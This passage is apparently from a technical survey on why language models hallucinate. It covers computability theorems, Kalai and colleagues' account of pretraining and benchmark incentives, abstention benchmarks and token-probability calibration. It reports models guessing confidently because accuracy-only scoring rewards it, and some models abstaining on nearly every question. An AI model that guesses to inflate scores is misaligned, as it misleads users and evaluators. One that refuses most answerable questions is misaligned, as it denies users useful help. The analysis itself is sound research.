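A model can recover from an error by writing that its last step was wrong and redoing it, as people do in some of the text it learned from. This helps most when only the final answer counts. It helps less in a biography where every sentence has to be true, because a later correction doesn't make the earlier sentence true. Recovery may also be harder than it appears from the table, because after an error the model may have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

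A verifier can make recovery much more likely. Miranda's example is the checker in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, which accepts or rejects what the model writes. Suppose a proof has ten steps of 100 tokens, and each step is right with probability 0.37. In one pass, the proof is almost certain to fail. If the checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets ten independent tries at each, at least one try at a given step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.90. In practice the tries aren't fully independent, since a model that can't produce the key idea may fail all ten in the same way.

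LeCun could reply that his e already allows for recovery. If e counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, errors are permanent by definition. Slips that the model can still correct don't count, so e may be much lower than the rate at which the model makes slips. The slide with the formula gives no value for e. For 5,000-token answers to be right 90% of the time, e would have to average about 0.00002, which is demanding but consistent with the formula.

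Miranda proposes to settle this by measuring how success falls with length in models that work with a verifier and checking which formula fits better, but reports no results yet. The compounding argument is a good reason to distrust long answers that nobody checks, but it doesn't show that their errors can't be corrected.

### A truth that no model on the list can match

Theorems about computation give a more general reason why errors might be unavoidable. Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string and always finishes with an output. A second function, f, gives the one correct output for each string. The model trains on examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs. They define a model as hallucinating if it still gets at least one input wrong however many examples it has trained on.

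Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. They list every model, with each stage of its training as a separate entry, and every possible question. They construct a set of correct answers that contradicts every entry. Here is a small version with three models whose answers are numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
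|---|---|---|---|
| Model A answers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B answers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C answers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A truth that makes each model wrong at least once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A truth that makes each model wrong from some question onward | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The upper truth adds 1 to A's answer to question 1, to B's answer to question 2 and to C's answer to question 3, so each model is wrong at least once. The lower truth differs from A's answer on question 1, from A's and B's on question 2, and from all three on question 3. A is then wrong from question 1 onward, B from question 2 and C from question 3. If the lists of models and questions both go on forever, the lower truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

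The proof requires a list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues point out that existing language models belong to such a list because their running time grows at most polynomially with input length. The training stages of a single model also form such a list. So for any computable model, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt, there is a computable ground-truth function that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.

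The proof defines the truth after the models are fixed, so it doesn't show that the facts of history or geography are like that truth. For any finite set of questions with fixed answers, a program that stores the answers makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that real models must hallucinate when people use them as general problem solvers, because their formal world is part of the real one. That follows only if the questions can involve any computable function.

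Their more concrete examples are tasks that need more running time than a model has. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, which is about a million for n = 20 and more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. No model with a polynomial time limit can complete such lists for every n, though few users need them.

Xu and colleagues limit the theorem to models that learn about the truth only from examples of inputs and outputs, so they consider it inapplicable to a model that can consult a database or a search engine. However, a model with a calculator is still a computable system, and the same method can construct a truth that the model and calculator together get wrong. A tool avoids this result only if it supplies information about the particular truth in question.

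Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs when judged against the same ground truth. They can do this because all possible programs fit on one infinite list. No program can compute this ground truth, since any program that did would be on the list and so would be wrong too.

### How infinitely many errors can be rare

The number of different questions a model gets wrong does not determine how often users see an error. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onward makes infinitely many different errors, yet users see one only about once in a million questions. If the model were instead wrong only on question 1, they would see an error half of the time.

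Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability of an error on a question drawn at random from those that people ask:

P(error) = P(the model's answer to S is not acceptable)

where S is the random question. They prove that some training method can make this probability as small as we like, whatever the truth is and however the questions are distributed. The theorem has conditions. The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions in use, their answers must be acceptable, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the guarantee is that training succeeds with a probability as close to 1 as we like, since an unlucky draw of examples can always leave out a common question.

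The proof uses a program that stores every question and answer in the training data and outputs an empty string for anything else. Because the probabilities of all question lengths must add up to 1, questions above some length are rare enough to ignore. Only finitely many shorter questions exist, so with enough data the stored questions will cover all but a negligible share of what people ask. The program still gets infinitely many questions wrong, but together they make up a tiny share of use.

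The amount of data is enormous, because 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this kind of exponential growth without assumptions about language or the truth. Real training exploits patterns that the theorem doesn't assume, such as the fact that a question means much the same in different wordings. The researchers present the memorizing program as a tool for the proof and don't recommend building it.

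Their result therefore gives no error rate for any existing model. It shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why errors are common, because the argument also holds for a model whose errors are almost never seen. If a model is often wrong, the cause must be its data or its training and inference methods. Lower bounds that follow from limited training data, by contrast, do concern how often a model errs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds a similar gap in arguments based on computational difficulty, because a task can be intractable in the worst case without being hard on average.

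The probabilistic reply also has a weakness, because the distribution of questions can change. The model that errs once in a million questions will be wrong every time if someone deliberately asks only questions from number 21 onward. A low error rate on past questions is therefore a poor guarantee for a system that faces attackers or that operators move to a new kind of work.

### Can a model avoid errors by abstaining?

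A model that replies "I don't know" to every question is never wrong, but it is hard for a model to answer many questions without ever being wrong. The theorem of Xu and colleagues allows a model to decline any number of questions, and its diagonal argument applies only once the model answers something outside its training data.

The axioms of a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest undecided. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses a classical result of logic to show that no system can always finish and also answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it can abstain on the undecided ones.

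If such a system existed, the statements that receive a "yes" would form a set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. A program could decide whether any statement belongs to this set by running the system. But logicians have proved that the provable and refutable statements are computably inseparable, meaning that no program can decide membership in any such set. The system therefore can't exist, even if it is allowed to abstain.

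A program can generate every possible proof in turn and stop when it finds one that proves or refutes a given statement. It never gives a wrong answer, and it eventually settles every statement that can be proved or refuted. On the rest, it runs forever. If it instead outputs "I don't know" after a time limit, it always finishes and is still never wrong, but it abstains on statements whose shortest proof or refutation takes too long to find. Raising the limit settles more statements, but no limit that a program could calculate from the statement is long enough for every provable or refutable one.

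This result doesn't apply to every subject. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so in principle an algorithm can answer every question in it correctly. But Xu and colleagues list it among the tasks on which time-limited models must fail, because the time needed to decide a statement grows at least doubly exponentially with the statement's length. A model that could detect when it was out of time could abstain instead of guessing. Imamura adds that the existence of an algorithm doesn't mean a deployed language model will follow it.

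Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

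The main proof is about deciding whether a program halts on every input. For a given system A, the proof uses a special program whose input is a program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always halts, the special program runs P on this same input and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise, it halts immediately.

If A is accurate, the special program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts. But A can never certify the special program. If it did, someone could give the program its own code and a record of the certification, and it would have to return an output different from the one it returns. So A must abstain, even though anyone who trusts A can conclude that the program halts.

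An accurate system stays accurate, but it can't give one answer that people can reach. Retraining it to handle this program creates a new system, and the same method then produces another program that the new system can't answer. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as a worst case, compatible with a system that solves a vast number of interesting problems.

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that only has to be calibrated, but they define calibration much more strictly than usual. If the system gives a program probability p of halting, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They prove that any such system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Suppose a system gives each of twenty non-random programs a 0.6 chance of halting, and twelve of them halt. The system is perfectly calibrated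 in the usual sense, but it fails their definition on all twenty because each program's actual chance is either 0 or 1. Their theorem limits a system's predictions about individual programs but doesn't prevent it from being calibrated over a set of them.

### Rare errors and known error rates

An error rate above zero can be too small to notice or too large to tolerate. If a model gets one answer in a million wrong, a person who asks it 20 questions a day would wait about 137 years for the first error, on average. With a model that gets 5% wrong, the same person would get an average of one wrong answer a day. The softmax and the diagonal argument apply equally to both models, so a user can't use either to work out which model they have. Even at the lower rate, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 100 wrong answers daily, which might be acceptable for film recommendations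 but not for drug doses.

The theorems are also compatible with estimating how often a model is wrong. Xu and colleagues derive from their main result the corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating, but preventing every error is much harder than measuring the error rate. If testers check 1,000 answers to randomly chosen questions and find 50 wrong, the error rate is probably between about 3.5% and 6.5%. If they check 3,000 and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. Neither calculation requires proving that any untested answer is right. A model's reliability would be predictable even if the compounding formula were true. A program given an error rate of 1% per token could attach a confidence of 0.37 to every 100-token answer and be well calibrated.

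Such estimates hold only for questions like those in the test, and only if the testers can recognize a right answer. A user who knows that 5% of answers are wrong still needs a confidence score with good discrimination to judge whether a particular answer is one of them.

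## Why do language models answer when they are unsure?

Language models often guess when they could write "I don't know". Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such guesses to two causes. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and for some kinds of fact a good predictor will also generate falsehoods. Developers then compare the finished assistants on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

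### Why pretraining rewards accurate probabilities

Researchers call the pretraining penalty, −log P for the actual next token, log loss. Suppose that in the training text the words "the museum is closed on" continue with "Monday" 70% of the time and "Sunday" 30% of the time. If the network gives "Monday" a probability of p and "Sunday" the rest, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

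The slope of this function, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is lowest.

| Probability given to "Monday" | Loss if "Monday" comes next | Loss if "Sunday" comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The same holds for any true probability q. The extra loss from predicting p instead of q is

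q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. A penalty that only counted wrong top choices would be 30% for every p above 0.5, so it would give the network no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.99.

The "true" probability here is how often a word comes next in the text, regardless of which day the museum actually closes. A real network has limited data and capacity, so it only approximates these probabilities, though tests of base models on multiple-choice questions suggest that some come close.

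### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines what good prediction implies for arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes conditions that are as favorable as possible. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, each contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true. The model writes without a prompt.

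Suppose the training data contain a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people who appear only once. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. The estimate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20%. This is because if you removed one of the million statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, and so would be new to anyone who had read the rest.

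Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the facts it generates with probability z make up, on average, a share of about z of real text. Birthdays from the training data make up only 80% of future birthday statements, so about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must be about people whose dates it has never seen. Even if it gets the names right, it can only guess the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false. A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the birthdays in its training data, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give those birthdays a total probability of 100% instead of 80%.

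The theorem of Kalai and Vempala states that, for at least 99% of training sets,

false-fact rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where m is the share of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of similar but false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The result assumes that all the statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. For lunches, H is so much larger than F that the third term hardly matters. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so the term is 0.82 and the bound falls below zero. This version of the theorem therefore can't prove the 20% figure.

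Kalai and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" in the training data. For birthdays it is

false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. They also show that a calibrated model can keep its rate down to about s, so the theorem can't be made much stronger.

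The bound depends on how often facts are repeated. Capital cities appear many times in the training data, so s is close to zero and calibration doesn't force any errors about them. The titles of books and articles also tend to appear several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason, since a network has to store much else. Models also make errors when they represent a problem poorly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the spelling. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D.

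Later work has questioned how well the original theorem applies to real models. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem's most basic form becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to measure how strongly one-off facts and miscalibration affect the rate of false output. The size of these effects varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they rely only on the qualitative relationship. The theory is better at explaining which facts a base model will get wrong than at predicting its error rate.

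### Judging text and generating it

The more general argument by Kalai and colleagues compares writing with judging. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A judge then sees a mixture, half of it real text (assumed to be valid) and half of it errors drawn at random, and has to say which is which. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if its probability of writing that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model,

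err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model writes an error. On the right, err_judge is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, and |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term is

δ = |G − R|

where G is the probability that a text written by the model is one it would accept, and R is the same probability for real text.

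The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. Each error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_judge. If the judge instead rejects valid texts that are common in real writing, a calibrated model must still write rejected texts as often as they occur there, to within δ. Rejected valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The other rejected texts it writes must be errors.

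Suppose a person's birthday isn't in the training data, though real text about them always gives the true date. There are 366 plausible replies, the 365 dates and "I don't know". The true date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 replies are errors. A model that guesses evenly among the dates gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every reply. It therefore misjudges the valid half of the mixture, which makes err_judge 0.5, and δ is 0 because it accepts nothing. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

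A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality. The model accepts only "I don't know", which makes up all of its output and none of the real text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A base model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must therefore be badly calibrated in this sense.

Pretraining discourages such a model, because log loss pushes δ toward zero. Suppose the texts a model accepts make up a share R = 70% of real text but only G = 60% of what it writes. If we multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the average loss at s = 1 is G − R, or −0.1. Raising s a little therefore lowers the loss, and training can continue until G matches R. This is the same calculation as in the museum example, with "accepted" and "rejected" in place of "Monday" and "Sunday".

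This kind of calibration concerns the distribution of text a model generates, not a confidence score attached to an answer. δ measures the difference between the model's text and real text at a single threshold. It can be zero for a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability.

The theorem also doesn't imply that errors are undetectable. The model that guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right once in 365 times. Its token probability therefore correctly shows that it is guessing, but a reader who sees only the date can't tell.

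Kalai and colleagues conclude that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. A system would never produce a falsehood if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, though this increases δ, so we need a further explanation for why finished assistants guess.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

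If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the score for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

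Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and take away t/(1 − t) points for an error, while abstaining still scores 0. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so an answer held with a confidence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. With a confidence of 0.8, the expected score is 0.2, and it should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, a slip that the later journal version corrects.)

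| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

An equivalent version gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error. This version has a close connection to proper scoring rules, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence p is above t, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

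(1 + y)/2 − (p − y)²/2

The first part depends only on whether the answer is right, and the second is half the answer's Brier score. A test that covers the whole range of thresholds therefore rewards calibrated confidence without the model having to state a number.

The benchmark SimpleQA shows how much the scoring matters. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) chose short questions with a single indisputable answer, and collected them adversarially against GPT-4's responses to make them hard. Graders mark each of the 4,326 responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark reports the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *HalluLens* (2025) describes an F-score that combines the two by taking their harmonic mean.

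OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's small models on this test. The last two columns apply the penalty rule to the page's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

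o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The comparison shows that accuracy can reward guessing, but it doesn't show that accuracy-based tests made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess.

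In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard that changes a model's behavior but not the model itself. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The experiment appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper, which uses "open rubric" to mean a test whose instructions state the scoring rule. Each cell gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

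| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

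The safeguard helps every model when a point is deducted for each error, but it appears to make every model worse if a developer looks only at ordinary accuracy. The small gains in the third column come from a different procedure, in which a model told never to abstain picks the better of its two answers. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized. It shows which scoring rules would favor the safeguard, but they didn't train any models under the new rules to see whether those models would guess less.

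### What models do when they may abstain

Some newer benchmarks penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 specialist questions and told them to answer only if confident. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Only three models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but answered about half of all questions wrongly.

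Some models in 2026 abstain far more often. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge with multiple-choice questions from January to September 2026, first with four options and then with "I don't know" as a fifth.

| Model | Abstained when allowed | Right among answers given | Right overall, "I don't know" allowed | Right overall, not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3.5% | 53.8% |
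| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.4% | 75.6% | 9.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.7% | 52.2% | 18.9% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6% | 69.9% | 10.8% | 37.5% |

GPT-6 Astra is almost never wrong when it answers, but whether it abstains too much depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the model would earn 7.6 points per 100 questions by always picking an option and only about 3 by abstaining as it does. If each loses 3 points, always picking an option would lose 85 points per 100 questions, while abstaining as it does would still earn about 3. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and warns that excessive abstention can severely limit a model's usefulness.

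Some models rarely abstain even when no option is right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removes the correct answers from questions and counts how often a model still answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% to 54% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, and the Qwen models answered 90% to 100%.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, by stating a confidence threshold, t, in the prompt. With t at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.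 Some models also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which the rule allows only if their confidence rose.

Poor estimates of their own accuracy were only part of these models' problem. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models do better. The four in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

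These results complicate the argument about incentives. GPT-6 Astra abstains on nearly everything in one test even though most benchmarks still reward guessing, so developers can evidently train against guessing before the benchmarks change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that a new scoring rule affects training directly only if developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores also influence training indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Training rewards can also set a confidence threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) notes that if right answers earn 1, errors −1 and abstentions 0, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of 0.5, whatever the question.

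Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating a threshold also makes a test less like ordinary use. People rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so the model usually has to infer this from the question.

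## Are token probabilities calibrated?

A model that should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold needs a confidence score, and the softmax provides one by assigning a probability to every token. In base models, these probabilities can closely match accuracy, especially when the whole answer is a single letter. Post-training and written reasoning often make them poorly calibrated.

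### The probability of a wording

For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, the sequence probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The length-normalized form, P(y | x)^(1/n), is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Both formulas score a single wording, but the model splits a true answer's probability among all the ways of wording it. For example, a model could answer a question about the capital of France in four ways.

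| Reply | Tokens | Sequence probability | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It's Paris | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 6 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model answers Paris 98% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.50. Length normalization doesn't fix this, because it gives the highest score to the full sentence, which the model writes less often than either of the shorter versions.

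Length normalization can also hide uncertainty about a single token. Suppose a 20-token sentence about a scientist contains a birth year with a probability of 0.1, and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each. The sequence probability is 0.08, but the geometric mean is 0.88 and the ordinary average is 0.95. The 19 high-probability tokens keep both averages high, even though the year is likely to be wrong.

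### Multiple-choice questions

With lettered options, the whole answer is one token, so different wordings of the same answer are not a problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format to test base models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. Each prompt gave a question followed by options labeled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. The questions came from large collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU, and from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions.

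The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. But accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on tasks where its accuracy was low.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It got worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, and when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and even 20 solved examples didn't help. Dividing probability among concrete options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

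Their calibration plots include the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one. With four options, three-quarters of the plotted probabilities belong to wrong answers, many of them obviously wrong, which makes it easier for a model to look well calibrated. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) from only the most likely option, and they note that this gives a larger error.

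### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Open-ended questions have no option letters whose probabilities can be compared, so Kadavath and colleagues turned them into true-or-false questions. The model first writes an answer at a temperature of 1. The researchers then show it the question and this proposed answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of both options. It is still a token probability, but it concerns the answer's correctness instead of its wording.

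*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* first tested whether models could judge answers written by people, using correct options from BIG-Bench and randomly chosen wrong ones. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it assigned to an answer being correct, was mostly close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. With 20 examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. This suggests that the model could already rank its answers and that the examples mainly corrected the scale of its scores.

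Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. If the samples for "Who was the third president of the United States?" include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the model can compare Monroe with Jefferson. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for computer programs and worked mathematics problems. Answers from smaller models were always easier to judge than those from larger models, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible.

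### How post-training changes the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. For each version, it plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU against how often those options were right. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, but the post-trained model's do not. OpenAI concludes that post-training hurt calibration significantly. The plots cover one model and one kind of question, and they come from the model's developer.

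One likely reason is that rewards and log loss favor different probabilities. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model writes A with probability p, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

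The reward keeps rising until the token probability p reaches 1. At that point the model gets the highest possible reward, but it is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.3.

Kadavath and colleagues saw this pattern in an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. That would happen if post-training had mostly sharpened the distribution. Multiplying every logit by 2.5 turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.89 and 0.11, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses this by dividing every logit by 2.5. The researchers warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

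If the reward causes the miscalibration, post-training that still uses log loss should harm calibration less. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the 7-billion-weight model Mistral: the base model, a version trained on example responses with the usual log loss, and that second version after further training with direct preference optimization, a preference-alignment method that does not use log loss. Only the last version was significantly miscalibrated. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from repeated samples, counting all wordings of the same answer together, so a change in phrasing can't explain the result.

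The chat format could also contribute to miscalibration. Earlier studies tested assistants only in that format, where replies often open with "Certainly" or "Sure" and the probability of the opening token is a poor guide to accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) therefore examines whether assistants are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow the format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the problem to the format, citing a finding that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

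Post-trained models can still have informative probabilities. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that options to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Options to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. However, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its own probabilities.

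### When written reasoning fixes the answer

Reasoning models raise a different problem because they write out their reasoning before the answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 step by step, and correctly reaches 408 in 60% of runs but mistakenly reaches 398 in the other 40%. In both cases its last line repeats the result above it, so the number there has a probability of about 0.999 even when it is wrong.

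The probability of an answer a, taken over all the reasoning the model might write, is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

where r is one possible piece of reasoning. For 408 the sum is about 0.6. The probability of the final token is only P(a | x, r) for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. It shows how well the answer fits that reasoning, and a wrong answer can fit wrong reasoning perfectly.

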